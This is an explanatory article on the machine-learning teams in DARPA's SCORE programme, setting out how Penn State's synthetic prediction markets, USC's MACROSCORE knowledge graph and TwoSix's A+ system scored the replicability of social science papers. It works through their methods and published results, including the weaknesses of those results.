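# Machine-learning teams in DARPA's SCORE programme: scoring the credibility of social science

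## What did DARPA ask the machine teams to build?

Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE) was a research programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. It began in 2019, and its main results appeared in April 2026. The programme tested whether people and machines can predict which published findings in the social and behavioural sciences will replicate, meaning that they hold up when other researchers test them again on new data. Three teams each built software that takes in a paper and produces a confidence score, an estimate from 0 to 1 of how likely one of the paper's findings is to replicate.

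Sarah Rajtmajer's team at Pennsylvania State University built Synthetic Markets, in which software traders bet on whether a finding will replicate. Jay Pujara's team at the University of Southern California built MACROSCORE, which relies on a graph linking papers, authors and citations. James Gentile's team at TwoSix Technologies built A+, which parses a paper into an argument structure and scores the result. Two more teams, repliCATS and Replication Markets, gathered forecasts from people.

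Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) reported in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that the machines' scores matched the spread of human scores modestly well but failed to separate findings that replicate from those that do not. Human forecasters were right about three-quarters of the time, according to *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), a summary by the Center for Open Science, the non-profit organisation that ran SCORE's replications.

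### Replicability, reproducibility and robustness

Researchers have long used these three words loosely, but SCORE's leaders gave each a fixed meaning, which the Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) sets out. Suppose a paper reports, from a survey of 500 employees, that people with flexible hours are more satisfied with their jobs. Repeating the paper's analysis on the same data tests the finding's reproducibility. Keeping the data but changing the analysis in some defensible way, such as adjusting for income, tests its robustness. Asking the same question with independent data, from either a new survey or an existing one that the paper did not use, tests its replicability.

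A finding can easily pass one check and fail another. If the pattern among those 500 employees arose by chance, it will reappear every time someone repeats the analysis on the same data, but it will probably not appear in a new sample. The Center for Open Science reported that in SCORE's tests, 74% of 143 papers reproduced at least approximately, and 49% of 164 papers replicated.

The second figure depends on what counts as success. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) mainly used the common rule that the new study must find a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. They also tried a dozen other criteria, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the criterion. How accurate a forecaster appears therefore depends partly on which definition of success researchers adopt.

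### The 2018 solicitation

DARPA's *Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE)* (2018), which invited teams to apply for funding, explains that the Department of Defense wanted to use social science to plan operations, guide investments and build models, for purposes such as deterrence and reducing extremism. But several large studies had found that many published results did not hold up, and the existing ways of checking them were slow and unreliable. Officials who couldn't tell which research was strong might rely on weak findings or ignore good ones.

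Adam Russell, the DARPA programme manager who conceived SCORE, had in mind a kind of credit score for science. He told The New York Times (2026) that such a score would show people which findings were solid enough to base a policy on and which "might make for a book in the airport".

DARPA split the work into three strands and barred any organisation from joining more than one. A data team would collect claims from published papers and test a sample of them by replication or reproduction. (A claim, in SCORE's usage, is one finding together with the statistical result that supports it.) Expert teams would find fast ways of getting people to score the claims. The algorithm teams would then use the claims and the human scores to train software. DARPA planned for 36 months in two equal phases, with the data and expert teams starting in January 2019 and the algorithm teams six months later. It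 set these targets:

| Strand | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Process at least 3,000 articles a year; test at least 200 claims | Process at least 3,000 articles a year; test at least 200 more claims |
| Experts | Score at least 3,000 articles a year, with at least 80% accuracy | Keep up the pace, with accuracy above 80% |
| Algorithms | Score a claim within 60 minutes; show that the approach works | Score a claim within 30 minutes; reach 75%, then 85%, then 95% overlap with the best expert scores |

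The algorithms had to be fast, and their scores had to be at least as reliable as those of the best human methods. Users had to be able to see which signals had produced a score and how. DARPA ruled out "blackbox" algorithms, meaning those whose outputs nobody could reasonably explain to a Defense Department user. The software also had to revise its scores as evidence changed, for instance after a retraction or a failed replication of a similar claim. The data team was to test whether the software could detect attempts to game it. DARPA let the machine teams choose which signals to use. Its suggestions included preregistration (a public record of the study plan, made in advance), signs of questionable research practices, press coverage, and the social networks of co-authors and reviewers.

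DARPA would check the experts' scores against actual replications and reproductions, but the algorithms' scores against those of the best expert method. The targets in the table suggest this was because a few hundred replications make a small training set, whereas people could score thousands of claims a year.

This arrangement had drawbacks. An algorithm that copied the experts perfectly would also copy their mistakes, which DARPA's accuracy target allowed on up to one claim in five. If it corrected those mistakes, it would overlap less with the experts, although DARPA's stated aim allowed for software better than people. The word "overlap" is also somewhat ambiguous. DARPA's list of technical goals described it as overlap between two distributions of scores, but two forecasters can give the same mix of high and low scores while assigning them to quite different claims. DARPA left the final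 metrics to be settled after it had chosen the teams, so the solicitation alone does not show how strict the test would be.

### The papers and claims

The Center for Open Science won the data role, with a three-year agreement potentially worth more than $7.6 million. Its first plan, described in *Can machines determine the credibility of research claims?* (Center for Open Science, 2019), was for a database of about 30,000 claims, of which experts would score about 3,000. The resulting database was smaller and relied more on manual work. *Next Steps for the SCORE Project* (Errington and Tyner, 2022) reports 7,066 claims, all extracted by hand.

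Those claims came from 3,900 papers that 62 journals published between 2009 and 2018. Psychology supplied the most papers (950), followed by business (766), economics (673), political science (551), sociology (515) and education (445). Business includes marketing and management, and sociology includes criminology. Tyner and colleagues explain that eligible papers had to be quantitative, use real data about people or human organisations, and report a positive result backed by a statistical inference. The sample therefore excluded claims that an effect is absent.

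Researchers completed replications for only a small part of this material, 274 claims from 164 papers. Practical constraints shaped the selection, because each replication needed a willing team, available data and an affordable design. Psychology made up 24% of the full sample but 35% of the papers with completed replications. A system could score the whole collection, but researchers could check its scores only against this smaller and somewhat different set.

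The work also outlasted DARPA's 36-month plan. Penn State's part ran from September 2019 to May 2023, according to *AI for assessing confidence in published findings* (Rajtmajer, 2023). *Confidence at Scale* (Center for Open Science, 2022) mentions four algorithm teams in the original programme, but the results published in 2026 cover three.

### How to judge a confidence score

Good scores have two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Scores are calibrated if they match how often claims replicate, so that about 80% of the claims scored at 0.8 do. They discriminate well if claims that replicate receive higher scores than claims that do not.

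If five of ten claims replicate, the base rate is 0.5. A forecaster who gives every claim a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, because half the claims do replicate, but the scores don't help a reader tell which ones will. Suppose a second forecaster gives 0.8 to five claims, of which four replicate, and 0.2 to the other five, of which one replicates. These scores are also calibrated, and they separate the claims that are more likely to replicate from those that are less likely.

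Two standard measures put numbers on the difference. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a claim that replicates and 0 for one that does not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

A lower score is better. The constant forecaster misses by 0.5 every time and scores 0.25. The second forecaster misses by 0.2 on eight claims and by 0.8 on two, so it scores (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10, or 0.16.

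The AUC (area under the curve) measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen claim that replicates has a higher score than a randomly chosen claim that does not, with ties counting as half. Five claims of each kind make 25 pairs. The second forecaster ranks 16 pairs correctly, ties on eight and gets one backwards, so the AUC is (16 + 4) / 25, or 0.80. The constant forecaster ties on every pair and gets 0.5, the same as guessing.

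Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it does not measure calibration. If the second forecaster had written 0.55 and 0.45 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the AUC would still be 0.80, but the Brier score would worsen to about 0.22. Accuracy, the share of claims on the correct side of 0.5, would not change either.

When Rajtmajer and colleagues refer to modest calibration, they mean a fit to the distribution of human judgments. A system can have this property without being calibrated against replication outcomes, and vice versa.

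### Earlier results that made the goal look reachable

Two studies published while SCORE was getting under way suggested that machines could do this job. In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) gathered 131 pairs of original studies and replications from four large projects in psychology and economics. They trained a random forest on features of each pair, such as sample size, effect size, p-value and number of authors. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of cut-offs. The statistical properties of the original result mattered most to the predictions. It also helped to know whether a study tested an interaction, meaning an effect that depends on a second variable. Only eight of 41 such findings replicated, compared with 48 of the other 90.

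The team then registered predictions for 21 further studies before anyone had replicated them. The model got 71% right, with an AUC of 0.73. The test was fair, and the result is respectable because chance affects whether a study replicates. If every effect were real and each replication had a 90% chance of detecting it, even the best forecaster could expect to get only 90% right.

Still, 71% accuracy means the model predicted 15 of the 21 studies correctly. Had three of those 15 gone the other way, accuracy would have dropped to 57%, the accuracy that always predicting failure achieved on the training data. On the same 21 studies, a prediction market among researchers had a lower average error than the model, 0.30 against 0.43. Altmejd and colleagues called the model a proof of concept and said the training set was arguably too small.

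In the other study, *Estimating the deep replicability of scientific findings using human and artificial intelligence*, Yang, Wu and Uzzi (2020) trained a model on the text of papers whose studies had passed or failed manual replication. In a talk that January, *The Replicability of Scientific Findings Using Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yang (2020) said that the model was trained on 96 studies and tested on 317 others, and that it beat both individual reviewers and predictions from statistics.

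A follow-up project trained a similar model on the main texts of 388 replicated studies and applied it to more than 14,000 psychology papers. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, found duplicate papers in the training data. They also found that the model's predictions tracked features that have no causal effect on replicability, such as writing style. Their criticism concerns the follow-up and does not overturn the 2020 result, but any system that learns from prose could base its predictions on such features.

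SCORE's task was in some respects harder than that of either earlier study. Altmejd and colleagues dealt only with laboratory experiments, used a model they described as a black box, and expected an editorial assistant to code each paper's features by hand. DARPA wanted software that could extract signals by itself from papers in fields as different as criminology and finance, and explain its scores. Both earlier models learned directly from replication outcomes, but SCORE's teams had only a limited set of these and trained their systems mainly to predict what human experts would say.

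## How did Penn State's software traders score a paper?

Synthetic Markets is modelled on human prediction markets, but Rajtmajer's team replaced the human traders with software. Traders in a prediction market buy shares that pay out only if an event happens, so the share price shows how likely they collectively think the event is. Researchers are fairly good at betting on whether studies will replicate. But as Rajtmajer explained in Penn State's *Scientists tap AI betting agents to help solve research reproducibility concerns*, human markets are slow and expensive, and ideally someone should run the replications at the same time so that traders have a real outcome to bet on.

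An extractor first turns a paper into 41 numbers. Software traders then use those numbers to decide whether to buy shares in the paper's main finding. The closing price, between 0 and 1, is the confidence score.

### The 41 features

Wu, Nivargi and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting the Reproducibility of Social and Behavioral Science Papers*, describe the extractor. It converts a PDF to text, searches the text for patterns such as "p < 0.05", and looks up the paper, its authors and its journal in online databases. The features fall into five groups:

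| Group | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | 7 | Lowest p-value in the paper; number of hypothesis tests; sample size |
| Bibliometric | 13 | Citations per year; share of references to the authors' own work; rank of the authors' university |
| Author | 5 | Number of authors; their average number of publications |
| Venue | 6 | The journal's citation score; share of its articles that anyone has cited |
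| Semantic | 10 | Whether the paper acknowledges a funder; how many later papers cite it for its methods; subject |

Most of these features describe a paper's reputation and surroundings. Only seven concern its statistics, and those were hard to extract. In a check on 37 papers, the text converter preserved 83% of the p-values that appeared alongside a test statistic, and often damaged the rest by dropping symbols such as "<". Only 59% of the numbers extracted as sample sizes were actually sample sizes. The extractor found a sample size in just 14 of the 139 papers that Wu and colleagues used for prediction, so they left that feature out, along with two others based on p-values. The features never included effect size. The extractor was therefore weakest on the kind of information that had mattered most in Altmejd and colleagues' model.

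Some of the coding was crude. The extractor recorded the lowest p-value anywhere in a paper, regardless of which hypothesis it belonged to. University rank ran from 0.99 for the top university down to 0 for the hundredth, but all other universities and missing values got a 2. Because the system compares papers by distance, this scale puts an unranked university closer to the top one than to the hundredth.

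Before turning to the market, it's worth seeing what ordinary methods could do with these features. Wu and colleagues trained ten standard classifiers on the 139 papers, all from psychology replication projects whose outcomes they knew. The best reached an F1 score of 0.68. F1 combines precision (the share of papers predicted to replicate that did) with recall (the share of replicating papers that the classifier caught):

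F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One of the two best classifiers caught almost every paper that replicated (a recall of 0.99), but nearly half of the papers it predicted would replicate did not (an implied precision of about 0.52). If half the papers in a set replicate, predicting success for every paper gives an F1 of 0.67. In one of the team's two rankings, the features most closely tied to the outcome were the share of self-citations and the number of authors, which are poor guides to the quality of a study's evidence.

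The abstract of Rajtmajer and colleagues' 2026 paper lists "interpretable feature-based modeling" among four methods behind SCORE's three systems, but doesn't match the methods to the systems. The phrase may well refer to these classifiers, since eight of the 2021 paper's authors also co-wrote the 2026 one. It could also describe the features that the market uses, or part of another team's system.

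### How a trader decides

*Design and Analysis of a Synthetic Prediction Market using Dynamic Convex Sets* (Nakshatri, Menon and colleagues, 2021) works out the market's mathematics. Each paper is a point in a space with one dimension per feature, so papers with similar features lie close together. The system places several traders at the position of every training paper. These traders can buy only "will replicate" shares if that paper replicated, and only "will not replicate" shares if it failed.

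The system then opens a separate market for each new paper. A trader measures how far the new paper (x) lies from its own training paper (h), giving each feature j a weight θ:

d = Σ θⱼ(xⱼ − hⱼ)²

It converts this distance into the value it places on a share:

value = σ(α(1 − d) + w(p − p₀))

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The number α sets how sharply the value falls with distance, and w sets how the trader reacts when the share price p moves away from its starting point p₀.

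Before the price has moved, a trader with α = 2 values a share at 0.88 if the new paper has exactly the same features as its training paper (d = 0). The value falls to 0.50 at d = 1 and 0.12 at d = 2. Since shares start at about 0.50, this trader will buy only when d is below 1. In Nakshatri and colleagues' experiments, the value also had to exceed the cost by at least 10%. Each trader therefore buys shares only for papers within a certain distance of its training paper.

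### How purchases become a score

A formula called the logarithmic market scoring rule sets the price, so a trader can buy at any time without needing a seller. If the market has sold y "will replicate" shares and n "will not replicate" shares, the price of a "will replicate" share is

price = e^(y/L) / (e^(y/L) + e^(n/L))

and the cost of buying k more is

cost = L × ln[(e^((y+k)/L) + e^(n/L)) / (e^(y/L) + e^(n/L))]

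L is the liquidity, which controls how far each purchase moves the price. With L = 10 and no shares sold, the price is 0.50. Buying five "will replicate" shares costs 10 × ln[(e^0.5 + 1)/2], or about 2.81, and moves the price to about 0.62. Each purchase raises the price of the next, so the first share costs 0.51 and the fifth 0.61. If the claim replicates, the five shares pay 5 in total, for a profit of 2.19. If it doesn't, the buyer loses the 2.81. If another trader then buys five "will not replicate" shares, the price returns to 0.50. With L = 100, buying the same five "will replicate" shares would move the price from 0.50 to only 0.51.

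The final price depends on which training papers are close to the new one, how many of them replicated, and how much money their traders have. If the new paper falls outside every trader's region, none of them trade, the price stays at 0.50 and the system gives no score.

### Training by profit

An evolutionary algorithm sets each trader's weights and other parameters. The system runs a market for every training paper, pays out according to the known outcome, and checks which traders made a profit. In the 2021 experiments, Nakshatri and colleagues started with five traders per training paper. After each round they kept the three most profitable and replaced the other two with new traders, made by mixing and randomly altering the parameters of existing ones. They ran 20 rounds, making smaller alterations as the market's errors shrank.

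They also proved that, if traders have unlimited funds, a market of this kind can match the outcomes of any finite set of training papers arbitrarily closely, provided no two papers with identical features had different outcomes. This shows that the market can memorise its training set, but not that it can predict outcomes for new papers. On a standard dataset for predicting heart disease, a random forest beat the market in five of six trials. The market did better in trials where more of the test cases attracted traders.

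One clear advantage of the design, given DARPA's ban on black boxes, is that the system records every trade. A user can look up which traders bought what and trace each one back to a training paper. A new paper scores high because it resembles certain papers that replicated. Whether that justifies the score depends on which features make them similar.

### The 2022 test

*A Synthetic Prediction Market for Estimating Confidence in Published Work* (Rajtmajer, Griffin and colleagues, 2022) tested the system on 192 papers from five earlier replication projects. The team used five-fold cross-validation. They split the papers into five groups, trained the system on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had served as the test. The market was right 89.4% of the time, which looks far better than the 71% that Altmejd and colleagues achieved.

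But the market scored only 68 of the 192 papers. The other 124 were not similar enough for any trader to bet on them. A user who needed an answer for every paper could toss a coin for those 124 and would get about 62 right. Together with the roughly 61 of 68 that the market got right, the total would be about 123 out of 192, or 64%.

A system that answers a third of the time and is usually right could still be useful, for instance to someone choosing which papers to rely on. But it is hard to know whether it would be as accurate on other papers. Each of the five projects contributed papers to both the training and the test groups, and success rates vary a great deal between replication projects. The published results do not rule out that a market could do quite well just because the features, which include the journal, the subject and the paper's age, reveal which project a paper came from.

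A follow-up on the same 192 papers had weaker results. In *Artificial prediction markets present a novel opportunity for human-AI collaboration*, Chakravorti, Singh and colleagues (2022) tried 441 combinations of liquidity, starting cash and trader arrival rate, but used only five rounds of training, compared with 50 in the earlier test. The combination with the best F1 scored 36% of the papers, with 79% accuracy on those. If coin tosses decided the rest, accuracy across all the papers would be about 60%. Raising the liquidity brought in more traders but made the predictions worse. Even at the highest liquidity, only about 42 of 1,080 traders took part in an average market.

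With so few traders active, one more can make a large difference. Chakravorti and colleagues simulated this by adding traders who always bought the correct outcome, at a rate of one per thousand. In the best market, F1 rose from 0.84 to 0.93. When they added traders who always bought the wrong outcome, at the same rate, F1 fell to 0.34. One likely reason is that a single purchase decides the prediction when nobody else trades. The team took this as a sign that a few well-informed people could help the market a lot, but a few confident and mistaken people could do at least as much damage.

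### Adding people to the market

The team then let people trade alongside the software, first in 2022 with 33 Penn State graduate students and 12 claims that had already been through a replication. *A prototype hybrid prediction market for estimating replicability of published work* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2023) reports that the software on its own made no trades on five of the claims and was right on two of the other seven. In four of the five markets where the software had made no trades, the students' purchases moved the price enough to bring software traders in.

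The mean absolute error is the average gap between the final price and the outcome (1 or 0). It was 0.497 for the hybrid markets and 0.552 for the software alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. Neither figure is good, since leaving every price at 0.50 would have given an error of 0.5.

*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, held in April 2023. The team trained the software on 402 replication outcomes, 89 of them from SCORE. Most came from psychology (252) and economics (99), with only eight from sociology, six from political science and five from education. For the test, the team set aside 30 other SCORE claims, five from each of six fields, whose outcomes were still unpublished.

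The markets stayed open for 12 hours. People received the papers two days ahead and had $25 to trade on each claim, while each software trader had $500 so that it would not run out. The team chose the market's settings to balance the influence of the two groups. In all six fields it ran one set of markets with software only and another with both. In economics, sociology and psychology it also ran markets with people only. The table gives the mean absolute errors, starting with the field where adding people to the software helped most:

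| Field | Software only | Hybrid | People only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political science | 0.480 | 0.386 | – |
| Sociology | 0.472 | 0.424 | 0.536 |
| Economics | 0.452 | 0.411 | 0.414 |
| Psychology | 0.528 | 0.523 | 0.378 |
| Education | 0.458 | 0.488 | – |
| Marketing | 0.430 | 0.490 | – |

People alone did much better than the hybrid markets in psychology, and software alone did better than the hybrids in marketing and education. These results do not support Chakravorti and colleagues' conclusion that hybrid markets consistently matched or beat both alternatives. The table cannot be used to rank the methods, because with five claims per field, a single claim can change the order.

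There are also errors in the reporting. According to the text, people beat the hybrid market in economics, but in the table the hybrid has a slightly lower error, 0.411 against 0.414, although people called more of the claims correctly, four against three. The sociology result has a more serious problem, which a crowdsourced, AI-assisted review on PREreview also spotted. For one claim the people-only price is 0.23, yet the same row lists the prediction as "replicated". If 0.23 is the price of the opposite share, the correct figure is 0.77, and the people-only error in sociology drops from 0.536 to 0.428, almost the same as the hybrid's 0.424.

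The number of participants is unclear too. The paper gives a total of 97, but the counts for the six events add up to 214. Many people must have joined more than one event, and some of them probably traded on claims outside their own field.

### Thirty claims, one answer

In the software-only markets, the final price of every claim lay between 0.61 and 0.76. The software therefore predicted that all 30 claims would replicate, and 17 did. Its accuracy was 57%, which anyone could have matched by predicting that every claim would replicate.

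The remaining figures are calculated from the published tables. The software's mean price was 0.674 for the claims that replicated and 0.658 for those that did not. Its AUC was about 0.62, which is better than guessing, but with only 30 claims a figure like that could easily arise by chance. Its Brier score was about 0.249, barely better than the 0.25 it would have scored by pricing every claim at 0.5. Prices in the hybrid markets varied much more widely, from 0.35 to 0.90, but their predictions were not much better. They called 16 of the 30 claims correctly and had a Brier score of about 0.246.

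Chakravorti and colleagues used mean absolute error, which is also a poor measure here because it rewards overconfidence. Answering 1 for every claim would have given an error of 0.433, lower than the averages for the software (0.470) and the hybrid markets (0.454).

People also traded by themselves on 15 of the claims and called nine or ten correctly, depending on how one reads the disputed sociology price. On the same claims, the software called eight correctly and the hybrid markets seven. These differences are too small to show that people were better, but they give no sign that adding the software helped.

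In 2022 the market left most papers unscored, but in 2023 it priced all 30 claims and gave them nearly the same price. The team's tuning may explain this. According to Chakravorti and colleagues, nobody trades if the traders' regions are too small, but if the regions are too large, everybody trades on everything and prices no longer distinguish one paper from another. The team chose settings meant to avoid both problems, but prices this close together are what one would expect if the regions were still too large. The published tables do not show how many traders took part in each of the 30 markets, which would be needed to confirm this.

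## How did the MACROSCORE and A+ systems read a paper?

MACROSCORE, from the University of Southern California, placed each paper in a network of authors, journals and citations. A+, from TwoSix Technologies, split a paper into its separate studies and their statistical tests. Both kept more of a paper's internal structure and context than Penn State's market, which treated each paper as a list of numbers.

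### MACROSCORE's graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as "paper A cites paper B" or "paper A appeared in journal C". *Assessing scientific research papers with knowledge graphs* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) used one to score papers. They reasoned that a paper's connections might indicate its reliability. For instance, a finding that builds on an unreliable result may be unreliable too, which a reader of that paper alone could easily miss.

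Sun's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Advances in understanding and leveraging structured data for knowledge-intensive tasks*, describes the method in detail. The graph contains papers, authors, institutions, journals and conferences, fields of study, and constants such as the year of publication. Ten kinds of relation link these items. The team called the links macro-level information and called facts about a single item micro-level information.

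The micro-level information about a paper consists of its abstract (or its title, if the abstract is missing) and 24 numbers. Some of the numbers, such as p-values, sample sizes and the number of studies, describe the experiments. Others record whether the data and code are open and whether the authors preregistered the work, or measure the paper's position in the citation network. The input to the language model in this system therefore never included the body of the paper.

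Some features rest on assumptions about prestige. Sun suggests that papers from prestigious authors or institutions, or in top venues, may be more reproducible (the team's word for what SCORE calls replicable). According to Cohen in *The Reproducibility Crisis in Science*, an article from the university's Information Sciences Institute, the team also used its graph to study how citations relate to gender. If citation counts partly reflect who the authors are, a score that uses those counts will too.

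Cohen reports that the team gathered data from over 250 million papers, but the graphs in the published tests were much smaller. To build them, the team started with the papers it wanted to score and kept only the items within two links of them in the Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of publications. For 2,362 papers from SCORE, this produced a graph of about 2.3 million items and 36 million links.

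### From graph to score

To make predictions from a graph, the system has to turn it into numbers. It gives every item and every relation a vector, a list of 100 numbers that works like a set of coordinates. The team tried three standard methods for choosing these vectors. The simplest, TransE, treats a relation as a step from one item to another, and measures how badly a link fits:

misfit = |v(paper) + v(relation) − v(journal)|

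Suppose each vector had only two numbers. If a paper is at (0.2, 0.5) and the relation "appeared in" is the step (0.3, −0.1), the journal should be near (0.5, 0.4). Other papers from that journal should also be near (0.2, 0.5). Training adjusts the vectors so that real links fit better than made-up ones. Papers that share a journal, authors and references therefore tend to be close together.

The team then used a method called LiteralE to mix in the micro-level information:

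new vector = g(graph vector, abstract vector, numbers)

SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, turns the abstract into a vector. A converter sorts the 24 numbers into bins, for example by taking logarithms and rounding them down. With natural logarithms, samples of 60 and 140 people would both become 4. The function g, learned during training, combines everything into one vector per paper, and a small neural network converts that vector into a score.

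In this design, a paper gets its graph vector only through training, so scoring a new paper means adding it to the graph and training again, or finding some shortcut. A new paper also has few or no citations, so the graph holds less information about it.

### Text and graph together

Pujara told Cohen that combining text and graph features let the team "do much better than either of those methods alone". The team tested this on two sets of papers. The first contained 70 papers from the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, an earlier large replication effort. The team counted a replication as successful if the original and new results, taken together, were statistically significant. This rule is lenient because a strong original result can outweigh a weak replication.

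The second set was the 2,362 SCORE papers. Their target scores were continuous values between 0 and 1, which Sun describes as the credibility of the papers' claims. These scores were almost certainly human forecasts, since SCORE completed replications for far fewer papers. The test therefore measured how well the system reproduced people's forecasts.

Sun used two measures. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average that the Brier score uses, so lower is again better. Kendall's tau compares every pair of papers and, if there are no ties, equals the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for guessing. The table gives the results, with ranges where the team tried three versions:

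| Information used | RMSE, 70 papers | Tau, 70 papers | RMSE, SCORE | Tau, SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random scores) | 0.608 | −0.064 | 0.323 | 0.004 |
| Abstract only | 0.477 | 0.069 | 0.134 | 0.168 |
| Numbers only | 0.473 | 0.070 | 0.138 | 0.103 |
| Graph links only | 0.493 to 0.513 | −0.086 to 0.057 | 0.153 to 0.167 | −0.028 to −0.013 |
| All three | 0.404 to 0.442 | 0.185 to 0.245 | 0.131 to 0.132 | 0.181 to 0.189 |
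| Yang and colleagues' text method | 0.440 | 0.119 | 0.133 | 0.193 |

Pujara's description fits the results on the 70 psychology papers. The best combined version had an RMSE of 0.404, equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.16, and ranked the papers much better than any single source of information. But 70 papers is a very small sample, and minor changes to the system had large effects. When the team replaced SciBERT with BERT, a general-purpose language model, tau rose from 0.245 to 0.330 in one version and fell from 0.244 to 0.191 in another.

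On the much larger SCORE set, the gain almost disappeared. The version that used only the abstract ordered about 58.4% of pairs correctly, and the best combined version about 59.5%. Yang and colleagues' older text-only method ordered 59.6% correctly, although its RMSE was slightly worse. Graph links alone ranked papers no better than guessing.

The low RMSE on this set is also less impressive than it looks, because most of the target scores were fairly close to 0.5. Sun doesn't report the RMSE for a constant answer, but the result for random scores gives a rough estimate. On average, random scores have a mean squared error 1/12 higher than a constant 0.5, so always answering 0.5 would have had an RMSE of about 0.146, compared with 0.131 for the best combined version.

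The experiment also can't show whether the links helped, because the team tested the abstract alone and the numbers alone, but not the two together without the graph. Any gain in the combined system could have come from adding the numbers to the text. The way the system handled the numbers did matter. Without the converter, tau on the SCORE set fell from 0.189 to 0.067 in the best-ranking version, well below the result for the abstract alone.

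### Explanation and gaming

MACRO-SCORE's web page, *Scoring Scientific Research*, promised explainable probabilistic models and new techniques to withstand gaming, or attempts to raise a paper's score without improving the research. DARPA had asked for both. The system in Sun's dissertation has neither. It passes a learned vector through a neural network, so a user cannot easily tell whether a low score comes from a small sample, an obscure journal or the wording of the abstract, and Sun reports no method for explaining individual scores. Gaming is a real risk because authors choose their own references and write their own abstracts, but Sun reports no test against it.

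Pujara told Cohen that the team was trying to build a public website where people could look up a paper and explore the graph and some of its features. The site would let users see the information behind a score, but not how much each part counted.

### How A+ took a paper apart

A+ concentrated on a paper's contents. *Toward A Robust Method for Understanding the Replicability of Research* (Gelman, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version, which TwoSix built with SIFT, a partner in Minneapolis.

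The software first converts a PDF to text and groups the text by formatting style. It keeps only the longest group, which it treats as the main content. This is a simple way to remove captions and footnotes, but it probably discards many tables too. The loss would matter most in fields such as economics, where authors often report their main results in tables.

Next, a neural network labels each paragraph as introduction, methodology, results, discussion, research practice (such as funding and conflicts of interest) or references. Gelman and colleagues trained it on 81,001 sentences from 838 social science papers, using the section headings as labels. It was not very accurate on single sentences, with an F1 between 0.56 and 0.60 for the four main categories, and it recognised only 47% of methodology sentences. Averaging over a whole paragraph should remove some of these errors.

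A second model picks out details of the sample and method, such as the number of participants, who they were, how the researchers paid them and why they excluded some. The team trained several language models on 558 labelled examples and tested them on 62 others. SciBERT did best, with an F1 of 0.70. About a third of the details it tagged were wrong, and it missed about a quarter of those it should have found. The software then converts the tagged phrases into usable values, so "one hundred and ninety-seven" becomes 197.

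Statistical results follow stricter conventions than prose, so the software finds them by matching patterns. It looks for 25 kinds of test and value, including p-values, F-tests, confidence intervals and odds ratios, and groups those that appear close together. For example, it stores "F(1, 27) = 3.37" and "p = .08" as two parts of one result. It also records whether the authors wrote "=", "<" or ">".

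Finally, the software rates each paragraph for readability, sentiment and subjectivity. Gelman and colleagues thought that unclear writing might make a study harder to repeat and a strongly positive or negative tone might indicate bias. These features are open to the objection that Mottelson and Kontogiorgos raised about writing style.

### Keeping studies separate

A+ joins all these pieces into a graph that the team called an argument structure, with the paper at the top and its introduction, studies and conclusion below. Each study has its own sample details and statistical tests. When the paragraph labels change from, say, discussion back to methodology, the software treats this as the start of a new study.

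Gelman and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a paper that contains two studies. The first has a sample of 24 and specifies the participants' race, while the second does not specify race. The small sample may be a reason to doubt the first study, but not necessarily the second, and the detail about race should count only towards the first. Penn State's extractor did not distinguish between studies in this way.

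The separation depends on correct paragraph labels. In another of the team's examples, a paper titled *A process model of affect misattribution*, the software correctly kept a sample of 68 apart from a sample of 55. But it also created a third "study", only 606 characters long and with no sample, even though it had found just two numbered experiments in the paper. For the second study, it recorded "three" as the reason for excluding a participant.

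The "argument structure" in this version was also more limited than its name suggests. The links in the example show which study a test belongs to and which section contains a claim, but not whether a test supports a claim or counts against it.

### The 11-study test

Gelman and colleagues trained a random forest to predict replicability, using psychology papers with known replication outcomes from a collection of about 150. They reported an accuracy of 0.90 and an AUC of 0.89, and said their method was more accurate than earlier ones, which had reached about 70%.

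The test set contained only 11 studies, two of them from the same paper. The model predicted ten outcomes correctly. Seven of the 11 studies had failed to replicate, so always predicting failure would have given seven correct predictions. The 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy runs from about 59% to nearly 100%, which includes the earlier methods' accuracy of 70%. The team does not explain how it chose the 11 studies, and acknowledges that the set was too small to determine which features worked best.

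The model also left out almost everything that made A+ distinctive, including the sample details, the paragraph labels, the ratings of the prose and the argument structure. It used only the study's p-value and whether the paper reported an effect size. The team had even collected some of the available features by hand. The result is some evidence that p-values help to predict replication, as Altmejd and colleagues had already found with a larger set of studies, but it doesn't test the system that the rest of the paper describes.

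### Later work on A+

Gelman and colleagues planned to test combinations of the richer features on more data and to build an interface where users could inspect the extracted details and predictions. They also planned to adapt SUNNY, an existing program that passes estimates of uncertainty through a large model. In A+, SUNNY would help work out how much confidence a paper's claims deserved, given the assumptions behind them.

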